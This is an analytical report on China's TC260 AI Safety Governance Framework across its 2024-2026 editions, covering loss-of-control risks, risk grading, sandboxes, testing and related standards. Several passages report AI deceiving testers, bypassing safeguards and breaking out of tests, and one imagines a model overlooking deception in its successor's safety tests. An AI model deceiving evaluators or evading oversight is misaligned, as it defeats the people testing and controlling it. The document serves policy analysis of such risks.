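Principle 1.5 reflects the same concern with present systems. In 3.0, TC260 names out-of-control behavior by agents, which companies already sell, as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Under cybersecurity, it separately lists attacks that agents start themselves.

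### AI that improves itself

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 also writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models and algorithms learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It then asks whether the speed and direction of that development could exceed what people can foresee and control.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building its successor. If a laboratory took 12 months to develop its first model, and each model cut the time needed for the next by a third, the second would take 8 months, the third 5.3 and the fourth 3.6. If this pattern continued, the total time for all the models, including the first, would never pass 36 months, because 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36.

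A laboratory can't produce an endless series of models in three years, so something must slow the process. If a chip shortage meant that each model took at least three months, the laboratory would settle at four models a year from the fifth one onwards. A regulator that needs six months to test each model would still fall behind at the third.

Controlling the direction of AI development is a separate difficulty. If a model helps write the safety tests for its successor and overlooks one kind of deception, the successor may pass despite being deceptive in that way, and then help write the next tests. People could read every test and still miss the gap if they rely on the AI to tell them what to look for.

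In the preface, TC260 says that signs of AI self-improvement have already appeared, and it asks for attention and vigilance. This is a stronger warning than one about a distant possibility, but the preface gives no evidence for the trend, sets no limit on self-improvement and doesn't identify a point at which developers should stop.

### Consensus rules on catastrophic risk

TC260 opens the principles in version 3.0 with a general statement that calls for active research into consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The matching passage in 1.0 contains no such call, and the published accounts of 2.0 don't mention one. TC260 doesn't define "catastrophic" there, so the term could cover runaway AI, a biological weapon or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country.

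The call is for research and commits no one to accept a rule, but it fits China's diplomacy that week. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026), published the day after 3.0, reported that Beijing backed a UN-led framework and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone.

More specific proposals for cooperation have come from outside the framework. Zheng Youde's *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, describes those of Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress and colleagues. They want a hotline between China and the United States for urgent AI safety problems, and working groups in which governments, companies and researchers compare tests. When the gain in safety clearly outweighs the risk of spreading dangerous abilities, the two countries would also share research on controlling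 models.

Zheng thinks 3.0 gives the two sides something concrete to discuss, because it lists behaviour such as deceiving testers and bypassing safeguards. This is a sensible place to begin, because officials can compare how they test for deception without first agreeing on whether AI will ever become self-aware or who should lead the industry.

### What the editions say about weapons

In 2024, TC260 placed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles under the misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The committee worried that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain or use such weapons. The same entry covered AI-designed cyber weapons.

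TC260 matched the weapons risk with two technical measures, removing features that people might abuse and tracing how customers use a system. In the same document, it also told developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training material. This third measure dealt most directly with the weapons information in a model, but the closing table listed it under data poisoning and data leakage, not in the weapons row.

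In 2025, TC260 renamed the danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons of mass destruction and explained how it could arise. According to Jiang, version 2.0 says that broad training datasets may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems can also retrieve information from outside sources. Terrorists or extremists might exploit both the knowledge and the retrieval, which would weaken existing weapons controls and threaten peace in every region.

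This is a different kind of loss of control, in which people lose control of knowledge while the AI may remain obedient. A model that answers a terrorist's question is doing what its user asked, so a circuit breaker that detects disobedience wouldn't stop it. The developer has to limit the knowledge the model contains, the information it can look up or the questions it will answer.

Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably acquire dual-use knowledge during training. They also quote one of its remedies, excluding sensitive weapons data from training. The 2024 edition had already recommended this in almost the same words, so TC260 improved its explanation of the danger more than it improved this remedy.

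The fuller explanation shows why filtering the training data is an incomplete remedy. Developers can remove a document about weapons, but removing all of chemistry and biology would make the model useless to students and medical researchers. Filtering also doesn't affect material that the model retrieves later, so developers would need to control its sources and its answers as well.

It is harder to tell where the 2026 edition places weapons of mass destruction. TC260 doesn't mention nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons in the preface, the principles, the inherent risks or the entries on agents and robots. Autonomous cyber weapons, which shared an entry with them in 2024, now appear in the new cybersecurity group. The other weapons could well still appear among the later application risks, since both earlier editions treated them as real-world dangers.

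Version 3.0 lists as an inherent risk that training data can leak out of a model's parameters. TC260's warning is about personal and other sensitive data and doesn't name weapons, but weapons knowledge could remain in a model in the same way.

### Has official concern deepened?

The wording is good evidence that TC260 has come to take catastrophic risk more seriously. Between 2024 and 2026, it added a principle on loss of control, an appendix on human control, a list of specific faults in models and a call for rules on catastrophic risk. The list of faults is stronger evidence than a general promise to keep AI safe, which is easy to make, because regulators can test for the listed faults and companies can fail those tests.

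Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that Beijing, by working through risks and countermeasures in technical detail, might be giving substance to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic. The 2026 entry on departures from expected behaviour is more specific than the passages they discussed, which strengthens their argument.

Senior officials have raised similar concerns outside the framework. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has stressed the need to manage AI's inherent and derivative risks, and that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for stronger AI security. It also describes officials turning the idea of human control into rules for agents that protect the user's power to decide. According to the same report, officials are suspicious of closed American models on national security grounds, so their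 concern is partly about foreign companies.

There is much less evidence of a change in practice. Version 3.0 is voluntary and, like 1.0, calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. TC260 puts that priority in the same opening statement as the call for rules on catastrophic risk, and doesn't explain there what should happen if the two conflict. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that intense academic debate about AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy, so officials may not act on every concern the drafters record.

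China's response to American calls for a slowdown is weaker evidence of its views on loss of control than it may appear. A government can take the risk seriously and still refuse to let a rival's companies set the pace. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September 2026, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) presents this as Beijing's position, but Su is an industry analyst. Zheng notes that Donald Trump also rejected Amodei's proposal.

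Zheng treats it as an observed fact that models have broken out of tests, but treats how often they would do so in ordinary use as a judgement about risk, and whether to pause development as a policy choice. Zheng thinks isolated cases under test conditions don't prove that AI is generally out of control or justify stopping all research, but still wants stronger controls on the behaviour that has already appeared.

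CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Version 3.0 seems consistent with this view because it treats dangerous behaviour as a fault that developers can find and control.

That confidence depends on good testing. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China's system for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models lagged behind the American one, and Wang Zhiwei's remark to CCTV News about missing guardrail tests suggests that gaps remained in 2026. The text box on unexpected behaviour relies on industry reports and cites no test by a Chinese regulator. None of these accounts describes a regulator delaying a model because it had deceived its testers, which would be stronger evidence of a change in practice.

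## How did the risk grades and recommended measures change?

TC260 proposed grading AI in 2024 but gave no scale until 2025, when it added five levels. In 2026 it named the same three grading dimensions as in 2025, reorganised its safety guidelines, and gave more prominence to supervised trials of new products.

### A grading proposal without a scale

In section 5.1 of Framework 1.0, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to their level of risk. It didn't specify the number of levels or the criteria for assigning systems to them. But in the framework's guidelines, it told users in key sectors to carry out "risk assessments and grading" themselves, so two hospitals could have graded the same diagnostic software on different scales.

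In Section 5.1, TC260 also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a certain threshold, as well as systems used in specific industries. Both kinds would need safety protection from design to maintenance. TC260 didn't set the threshold or name the industries.

A capacity threshold and a list of industries would cover different dangers. The threshold could apply to a powerful model that only its developer's staff have used, while the list could cover a simple program that calculates drug doses.

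### Five levels and three dimensions

Version 2.0 grades risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. SESEC also notes that TC260 had previously discussed grading AI systems, whereas it now graded their risks. The change could matter when one system has several risks. For example, if a chatbot can read customers' addresses, leaking them would be more serious than giving the wrong opening hours.

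The scheme was a first attempt. The CAC's notice, in Geopolitechs' translation, describes the drafters as "exploring risk grading methods". Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and report that TC260 wanted sector regulators to adapt it. Some adaptation is unavoidable, because counting customers can measure scale for a bank but not for a single control room that may serve a whole city.

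The top level also differs in meaning from its European counterpart. As DLA Piper notes, the European Union's AI Act calls its highest level "unacceptable", and it bans the practices in that level. The published accounts of 2.0 don't mention a ban on anything TC260 would grade as extremely serious.

### An illustrative comparison of a shop and a power grid

Suppose a small shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about returns, and a power company uses AI to help run part of a city's grid. The scores below are invented and range from 1 (low risk) to 5 (extremely serious risk). The published accounts of 2.0 don't explain how to score each dimension or combine the scores, so the table uses two methods.

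| | Shop's chatbot | Grid system |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 1: a wrong answer costs someone a trip | 5: an error can black out a hospital |
| Level of intelligence | 3: a general language model | 2: a narrow program that predicts demand and proposes switching |
| Scale of use | 1: 50 customers a day | 4: two million residents |
| Average, rounded | 2: moderate | 4: major |
| Highest score | 3: considerable | 5: extremely serious |

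The grid system gets the higher grade under both methods, even though it is less intelligent than the shop's chatbot. Taking the highest score makes sense for the grid because a simple program can still cause a blackout. It is harder to justify for the shop, whose grade rises only because its chatbot runs on a capable model.

However, averaging would be a poor way to grade a powerful unreleased model. If the model scored 5 for intelligence and 1 for each of the other dimensions, its average would round to 2, the same as the shop's chatbot. The capacity threshold in 1.0 could have covered such a model without anyone grading its use. A draft national standard on grading from July 2026 instead applies the strictest level, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026).

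The grade depends on the use as much as on the model. If a poisons hotline adopted the shop's chatbot, the chatbot's intelligence score would stay at 3, but its scenario score might rise to 5. Anyone who puts an existing system to a new use therefore needs to grade it again.

### Grading and registration in 3.0

TC260 names the same three dimensions in principle 1.2 of version 3.0 and adds that measures should be based on the grade. Version 3.0 also has a separate appendix on grading, about three pages long in Chinese.

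TC260 seems likely to have kept all five risk levels in version 3.0, since the July draft standard also has five. This is unconfirmed because the comparison here covers 3.0's principles and contents list, but not the wording of Appendix 1 or sections 3 to 5.

CCTV News reported that 3.0 puts more emphasis than earlier editions on matching measures to the level of risk. The idea dates from 1.0, which proposed testing based on risk levels. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar, told CCTV News that a company could adjust its safety measures over time, making them stricter when it finds a high risk during development and lighter when the risk is low. For example, the power company might start with light checks while its system only predicts demand, then add stricter ones before letting the system cut power to a district.

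It is unclear whether the later versions kept the registration proposal. Published accounts of 2.0 mention grading and assessment but not registration, and the word doesn't appear in the principles or section headings of 3.0. TC260 may still recommend registration in the sections on overall policy design or safety management.

Companies already register many AI services under binding rules. By the end of 2025, they had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC, according to China Briefing. Those rules mainly cover services for the public, so dropping the proposal would make little difference to an ordinary chatbot. It would matter more for a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

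### From roles to stages

TC260 wrote the 2024 guidelines for four groups. In 2025 it rearranged the guidelines by stage, from research to use, and the section headings in 3.0 follow the same order.

| Group in 1.0 | Guidelines | Closest stage in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and algorithm developers | 10 | Research and development |
| Service providers | 10 | Building and deployment; operation and management |
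| Users in key sectors | 9 | Operation and management; access and use |
| General users | 6 | Access and use |

Version 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, although Geopolitechs describes it as a declaration and 2.0 as an instruction manual with more than 30 measures for the different stages. Some of the measures that Geopolitechs cites from 2.0 were also in 1.0. In 2024, TC260 told developers to make sure commercial versions could revert to earlier ones, and told users not to enter sensitive information unnecessarily. Checking outside tools for vulnerabilities during deployment is a better example of the detail added in 2.0.

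The new order helps organisations that have more than one role. Suppose a hospital downloads an open model, trains it further on its own records and gives it to its doctors. Under 1.0, the hospital was a developer, a service provider and a user in a key sector, so it had to combine 29 guidelines from three lists. It can now work through the guidelines in the order of the project's stages. SESEC expects this life-cycle approach to leave fewer gaps, which is probably true for the hospital.

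The drawback of arranging guidelines by stage is that it doesn't show who is responsible. For example, a hospital, the contractor that installed its appointment tool and the company that made the tool may all have taken part in deployment. If a flaw in the tool exposes patients' names, each could argue that one of the others should have checked it. In 2024, TC260 told service providers to review developers' statements of responsibility so that responsibility could be traced back through every model in a product. Organisations that follow guidelines arranged by stage need to assign these duties in their contracts.

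Principle 1.3 of version 3.0 still calls for clear duties for developers, service providers and users, much as the matching principle did in 2024. The CCTV News report says that 3.0 makes responsibilities clearer. It describes the government as responsible for rules, standards and monitoring, and companies for building safety into every step from design to withdrawal. This division between the state and industry is sensible, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the hospital and its suppliers.

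### More specific measures

For most attacks on models, version 1.0 gave only general advice to develop the models securely. According to Geopolitechs, the technical measures in 2.0 include adversarial training, in which developers train a model on misleading inputs paired with the correct answers. A car's camera system, for example, might learn from thousands of pictures of stop signs with stickers on them. This gives engineers a specific task, though the system may still fail on a kind of sticker it hasn't seen.

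In version 3.0, TC260 arranges the technical measures under the three classes of risk and reduces the governance headings from ten in 2024 to five. The official announcement, published by Xinhua, says only that TC260 "optimised and adjusted" the measures, so most of the public explanation comes from interviews and news reports in the week of the launch.

| Subject | In the text of 3.0 | In launch-week coverage |
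|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | A recommendation in principle 1.1 and a section on setting them up | An expert says that China uses them |
| Open models | A risk entry on safeguards that users can remove | An interviewer mentions prohibited acts |
| Testing | Technical monitoring and early warning, in principle 1.5 | An expert describes three layers of checks |

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with more flexible rules. In principle 1.1, TC260 recommends sandboxes to allow room for mistakes and correction in new technologies, but it also calls for timely action against dangers to the public, national security and human survival.

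Version 1.0 mentioned sandboxes only as a way for developers to test models in a simulated environment. This is a technical sandbox, which isolates software from other systems. Version 3.0 also uses the word in this sense when it discusses agents that carry out cyberattacks. A product can be in a technical sandbox and a regulatory sandbox at the same time. The published accounts of 2.0 don't mention regulatory sandboxes, which suggests that TC260 added them in 2026.

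Regulatory sandboxes fit principles that TC260 has had since 2024. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, connect sandboxes with "inclusive and prudential regulation" and agile governance, both of which appear in the framework's principles. They found that Chinese research on sandboxes had concentrated on financial technology. Lü, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Agile*, say sandboxes have spread to AI because older forms of regulation can't keep up with the technology.

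A hypothetical trial of an agent that books hospital appointments might begin with 500 volunteers. The regulator and the company would first agree on which rules to relax, which mistakes the company must report and what would end the trial. Staff would check every booking for six months. The regulator could then approve wider use, ask for changes or stop the project, and it might also find that one of its rules was unnecessary.

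The main weakness is that a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If the agent makes a dangerous booking once in 10,000 attempts and the volunteers make four bookings each, 2,000 in total, the trial has an 82% chance of missing the problem (0.9999^2,000). At five million bookings a year, the same fault would occur about 500 times. A sensible regulator would increase the number of patients in steps and keep monitoring after the trial.

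A patient may lose treatment because of a missed appointment that the company learns from, so the volunteers need to know the risks and have a way to get compensation. The framework can't exempt anyone from the law, so a regulator with legal authority would have to grant any exemption.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft 3.0, told CCTV News that China uses sandboxes and other mechanisms to give AI innovation room for error. The remark shows that people close to the drafting take the idea seriously, but it includes no example of an AI product being tested this way.

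### Rules for people who download open models

The 2025 edition advised assessing the flaws that open models pass on, and launch-week coverage suggests that 3.0 goes further. In the CCTV News interview with Wen, the interviewer said that 3.0 strengthens the management of open-source and supply-chain safety and specifies what people who download and use open models must not do.

China Daily's English version presents the remark about open-source and supply-chain safety as Wen's own and leaves out the prohibited acts. Wen doesn't discuss those acts in the Chinese transcript either, and answers with the general point about adjusting safety measures to risk. So the only evidence for the prohibited acts in this coverage is one sentence from a journalist, who didn't list them.

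Rules for users would still make sense, because TC260 warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards. If removing them is one of the prohibited acts, a company's lawyers could stop its engineers from doing it, though a criminal would ignore the rule.

### Three layers of testing

In 2024, TC260 told developers to test their products regularly, write detailed reports and propose improvements. In 2025, it called for an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer considered this one of its most notable recommendations, but warned that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature.

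Li told CCTV News that the three layers are companies' self-assessments, outside verification and official spot checks. Li also wants testers to change the content and settings of their tests as the technology develops. Changing the tests matters because developers can train a model to pass a familiar test without making it safer in other situations.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault. The companies find 120 of the faults themselves, and outside testers find half of the remaining 80. If regulators then inspect 50 systems at random, they can expect to come across only two of the 40 remaining faulty ones. Random checks on this scale would mainly give companies a reason to test honestly.

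Regulators could find more problems by inspecting the 50 systems with the highest risk grades. But if companies grade their own systems, some may choose low grades to avoid inspection. Regulators would then also need to check some systems with low grades, starting with those that have many users or control something important.

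## Which bodies and standards stand behind each edition?

The standards committee TC260 issues the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), but the named drafting bodies have changed from year to year. Not all related standards and policies came from the framework. TC260 published safety requirements for generative AI six months before Framework 1.0, and the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy on agents four months before 3.0. Risk grading is the clearest example of an idea that moved from the framework into a draft standard.

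### One committee with two superiors

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, but on AI it works under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the CAC. Both relationships matter because TC260 produces two kinds of document.

TC260 can release a technical document, such as an edition of the framework, in its own name. For a national standard, TC260 manages the drafting and the two standards authorities above it issue the result. The requirements for generative AI have taken both forms. TC260 released the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as a technical document on 29 February 2024. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is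 a national standard better known as GB/T 45654-2025. The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, twenty months after the first version was released. TC260 published two editions of the framework in those twenty months.

Databases of AI rules tend to make the framework look more like law than it is, although it is a committee's voluntary guidance. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* marks the first edition as "enacted", and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* files the second under "cybersecurity regulation". China Daily gives the same impression by crediting the third to "the Chinese government".

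Some of the wording comes from above the CAC. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. A CAC official cited this passage in a Q&A translated by Sinocism. The same Chinese phrases appear in the same order in principle 1.5 of TC260's third edition, on preventing loss of control. Principle 1.5 therefore at least partly reflects an instruction from the top leadership, so it is weaker evidence of the drafters' own views than the detailed list of faults in models.

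### Who drafted each edition

Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the work on the first edition and gathered opinions from across the AI community, and that the CAC coordinated the release. The published accounts name no drafting institutes for this edition.

A different body, CNCERT/CC, led the second edition. This national centre for responding to cybersecurity emergencies organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write it. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) describes the edition as a joint product of these groups. The official the CAC quoted at the launch came from CNCERT/CC. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements listed Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories, universities and the most influential technical organisations close to the government.

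According to the announcement carried by Xinhua, TC260 itself organised the work on the third edition. The announcement also names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies (a research institute under the CAC) and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center.

| Edition | Organiser of the drafting | Participants named |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | TC260 | None in the published accounts |
| 2.0 (2025) | CNCERT/CC | Alibaba, Huawei and others, in the acknowledgements |
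| 3.0 (2026) | TC260 | Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies; Data and Technology Support Center; others unnamed |

CNCERT/CC may have contributed to version 3.0 even though the 2026 announcement doesn't name it. The Chinese sentence follows the two names with *deng* (等), meaning "and others", and then refers to research institutes and companies in general. The edition also adds a group of risks on cyberattacks, CNCERT/CC's speciality, so the centre was probably consulted. The acknowledgements at the end of 3.0 may confirm this. The announcement shows that the organising role passed from CNCERT/CC to TC260. Like CNCERT/CC, all the bodies it names are under the CAC or guided by it, so the change gives little reason to think that control of the project moved elsewhere.

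The lists of drafters in the two documents on generative AI show more of the organisations involved with TC260. CNCERT/CC is listed second in both. The national standard lists 41 organisations, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, all of which would have to apply it to their own services. These companies know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests that their models can pass.

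Some of the experts who explain the framework to the public also help write TC260's other documents. Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor who praised 2.0 for taking extreme risks seriously, is listed as one of the main drafters of the February 2024 requirements. The main drafters listed for the national standard include a Wang Yingchun, who is probably the Shanghai researcher who called 2.0 a "major leap". Their comments are a poor substitute for an outside review, though they are a good guide to what the drafters wanted to achieve.

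### Does the framework help the CAC compete with other agencies?

Geopolitechs argued, when discussing version 2.0, that the yearly framework keeps the CAC influential, but it named no domestic rival. The case that the CAC is competing with other Chinese agencies therefore depends on what those agencies have been doing.

The industry ministry has been the most active of them. In March 2026 it asked for comments on plans for 121 industry standards, including one on the safe use of the Model Context Protocol, according to a headline in National Business Daily. The protocol is a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. TC260 covers the same connections in its 2026 entry on the tools that agents call. If a company links its accounting software to an agent, both TC260 guidance and a ministry standard could therefore apply to the same code.

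This overlap makes a yearly document useful to the CAC. The framework doesn't need another ministry's signature, and it can cover jobs, robots and electricity use, which an internet regulator could hardly regulate alone. If another agency later writes rules on one of these subjects, TC260 will already have named the risks and suggested measures.

"Rivalry" may still be too strong a word. The CAC issued its policy on agents jointly with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency. Other ministries also work inside TC260. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, listed first among the drafters of the national standard, belongs to the industry ministry, and the list also includes a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. These institutes can object while a text is still a draft. The CAC's advantage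 seems to be that it guides the committee where they meet.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Principle 1.4 of version 3.0 calls for international cooperation through "authoritative" and open platforms, and names only one, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, two months before TC260 released the new edition, and any sovereign state may join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

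The organisation is an intergovernmental body outside the United Nations system. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xi gave the keynote speech at the conference where China launched the body, and presented it as part of a fairer global system for governing AI.

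In 2025, according to Geopolitechs, TC260 wanted to develop global rules through the UN, the G20 group of large economies, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the BRICS group of emerging economies. China then had no comparable organisation of its own to name. The new principle gives the most prominent place to an organisation headquartered in Shanghai, but it doesn't reject the other forums, since it mentions the organisation as one example among several platforms. It also calls for countries to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

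Geopolitechs expected the organisation to represent China and its allies abroad while the CAC concentrated on rules at home. It also expected the organisation to replace the China AI Safety and Development Network (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, France and the United States. The first prediction fits principle 1.4 well, but the second is less convincing because the two bodies are so different. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described CnAISDA as a victory for a group of Chinese policy advocates who had long warned about catastrophic AI risks. A domestic network of experts can test a Chinese model and discuss the results with foreign scientists, whereas an organisation of 29 governments would first have to agree on who may test whose models.

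Outside experts disagree about how the organisation will affect safety. One contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, thinks the organisation could make AI safer worldwide if it encourages stricter testing and wider use of good standards. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero sees it as part of China's plan to dominate the next phase of AI. Both could be right, since a country that exports its models and standards together may both improve testing and gain influence.

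Some of TC260's requirements would be easier to use abroad than others. A rule that developers keep records of their training data could work in Brazil much as it does in China, but a rule on forbidden content would need a list based on Brazil's own laws.

### Safety requirements that came before the framework

The framework has influenced Chinese standards, but several of its main ideas were already in TC260's requirements of February 2024. Providers of generative AI were asked to watch for long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that could be used to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. Six months later, Framework 1.0 had separate entries for self-copying AI and AI-assisted weapons.

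The requirements also covered the training of data annotators and, according to the translators' introduction, the security of the hardware and software supply chain. Framework 1.0 listed both subjects among its inherent risks, so it partly restated, for a wider audience, concerns that TC260 had already raised with companies.

The two series then diverged. The warning about long-term risks was in a chapter of general provisions, which called for attention to those risks but set no threshold for companies to meet. The national standard has no such chapter, and its introduction focuses on public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. TC260 expanded the framework's material on loss of control. As a result, the detailed tests developed mainly around content and data, while the most extreme dangers remained in voluntary guidance.

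The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, 29 of which concern content that counts as "illegal and unhealthy information". At least 90% of a model's answers in a test sample must be free of all 31, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. The test therefore measures the general quality of the output and would be a poor way to detect a rare answer that helps someone build a weapon.

### Following one requirement from document to standard

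Both series include a duty to know where training data comes from. This duty shows the order of events better than a general comparison does because its wording changed so little.

| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260's safety requirements | Records for data a company collects itself; licences or contracts for other data; a 5% limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content in any source |
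| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Advice to use truthful, diverse data from legitimate sources |
| April 2025, in force from November | GB/T 45654-2025 | Nearly the same duties and limit as in February 2024 |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Missing records and a failure to ensure legal sources, listed as a risk |

Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service model on 50,000 recorded telephone calls bought from a data broker. Under both the 2024 requirements and the standard, the company needs a valid contract and commitments from the broker about the source, quality and safety of the recordings, with supporting documents. The company must review these commitments and documents, and it may not use the calls if the broker can't provide them. If the recordings contain personal information, the company also needs the consent of the people concerned.

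The 5% limit works separately. Before collecting from a source, the company checks a sample, and if more than 5% of it contains illegal or unhealthy information, the company must not collect from that source. It checks again after collecting. If 4% of a forum's ten million posts were forbidden, the forum would pass, but the company would have to filter out those 400,000 posts. At 6%, the company couldn't collect any of the forum's posts, however useful the rest were.

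Framework 1.0 covered this subject in much less detail than the document that came before it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both texts, notes that the standard is based on the February 2024 document rather than on Framework 1.0. A draft of the standard existed by May 2024, four months before Framework 1.0 came out.

In this case the requirement became a standard before TC260 listed the corresponding failure as a separate risk in 2026. That order helps companies, because a developer that reads about unclear data sources in version 3.0 can check the standard to find out which records to keep. Many other entries in the framework have no matching standard.

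TC260 has written companion standards for other data risks. GB/T 45674 covers annotation, and GB/T 45652 covers the data for training and fine-tuning. The annotation rules in the main standard closely match the framework's entry on annotation risks. The framework lists incomplete guidelines, poorly qualified annotators and labelling errors, and the main standard requires written rules, training and assessment for annotators, and review by a separate person.

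### Labels on AI-generated content

Sheehan and Singer use labelling as evidence that the framework leads to standards. The labelling standards took effect after version 1.0, but the duty to label is older than the framework. Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar content, have required providers to label material that might mislead the public.

The CAC published its draft of more detailed labelling rules on 14 September 2024, five days after Framework 1.0, so the two texts must have been in preparation at the same time. The final rules took effect on 1 September 2025 together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. An AI-generated photograph of a flood, for example, would carry a visible notice and a hidden record that a website's software can still detect if someone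 crops the notice out.

GB/T 45654 refers providers to these national rules for labelling and adds no method of its own. Framework 1.0 also recommended labels, so by late 2025 labelling was advice in the framework, a cross-reference in a recommended standard and a legal duty. A company that reads only the framework could easily mistake the legal duty for advice.

### Grading went from the framework to a draft standard

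Grading much more closely followed the path Sheehan and Singer describe. Soon after adding the five levels in 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn them into a formal standard. SESEC reported the planned title as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application* and expected the grading principle to lead to further national and sector standards.

The July 2026 draft appeared about ten months after the invitation. This is good evidence that the framework can set TC260's agenda, because an earlier requirement doesn't explain the scale and the committee began work on the standard almost as soon as the framework was out.

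A finished standard could differ from the framework, so companies that base internal procedures on the framework's levels should keep those procedures easy to change.

### Policy on agents came before version 3.0

For AI agents, by contrast, the joint policy (the Implementation Opinions) came out by 8 May 2026, before both TC260's July guidelines on agents and version 3.0. Officials had therefore already chosen their general approach by the time the framework's long appendix on agents appeared.

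In the question-and-answer document that Sinocism translated, a CAC official says the main dangers from agents are leaks of private information, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. The official attributes these to agents' autonomy and wide permissions. Version 3.0 includes all three, and TC260 uses the same Chinese phrase for the third, *xingwei shikong* (行为失控), when it discusses agents in principle 1.5.

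The opinions promote agents at least as much as they restrain them. The official calls them a concrete step in carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar products by 2027. The official also promises "bottom lines and red lines" for developers, with safety built into research, deployment and marketing.

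If this target requires a ministry to show by 2027 that most of its sector uses agents, officials will look for a way to follow TC260's advice on limiting an agent's permissions without delaying the project. That may be good for security, since limiting permissions takes little time or money. Advice that takes more of both, such as running months of supervised trials, will be harder to reconcile with the deadline.

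The announcement of version 3.0 includes no plan for new standards. If TC260 took four months to publish one, as it did after 1.0, the plan would appear around January 2027. In the week of the launch, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that industry associations could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, which an association issues for its members. Some of these could later become industry or national standards. Tang said associations could also publish case collections and share incident reports. This approach would suit AI agents, because the companies that install them will usually see a new kind of failure before a national committee does.

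### How much force do the standards have?

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, but companies can't always treat it as optional. China's binding interim measures on generative AI require certain public services to file with the authorities. TC260's 2024 requirements called for providers to carry out a safety assessment for this filing and submit the report. GB/T 45654 also supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot has a strong reason to meet the standard, because a poor assessment could delay the launch.

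This mechanism works best before a service launches. If a company files in March and replaces the model four times by September, its assessment no longer describes the current product. Under the standard, developers should test again after updates, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they did.

CSET's translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the "cutthroat competition" among its AI companies and how quickly they replace their models. They cite no violations, so this is a judgement about incentives, and it is more persuasive for some clauses than for others. An inspector can quickly check whether a company has a contract with a data broker. But checking that everyone named in a billion web pages agreed to the use of their personal information is impossible in practice, and a company that tried to obey that clause strictly would fall behind competitors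 that didn't.

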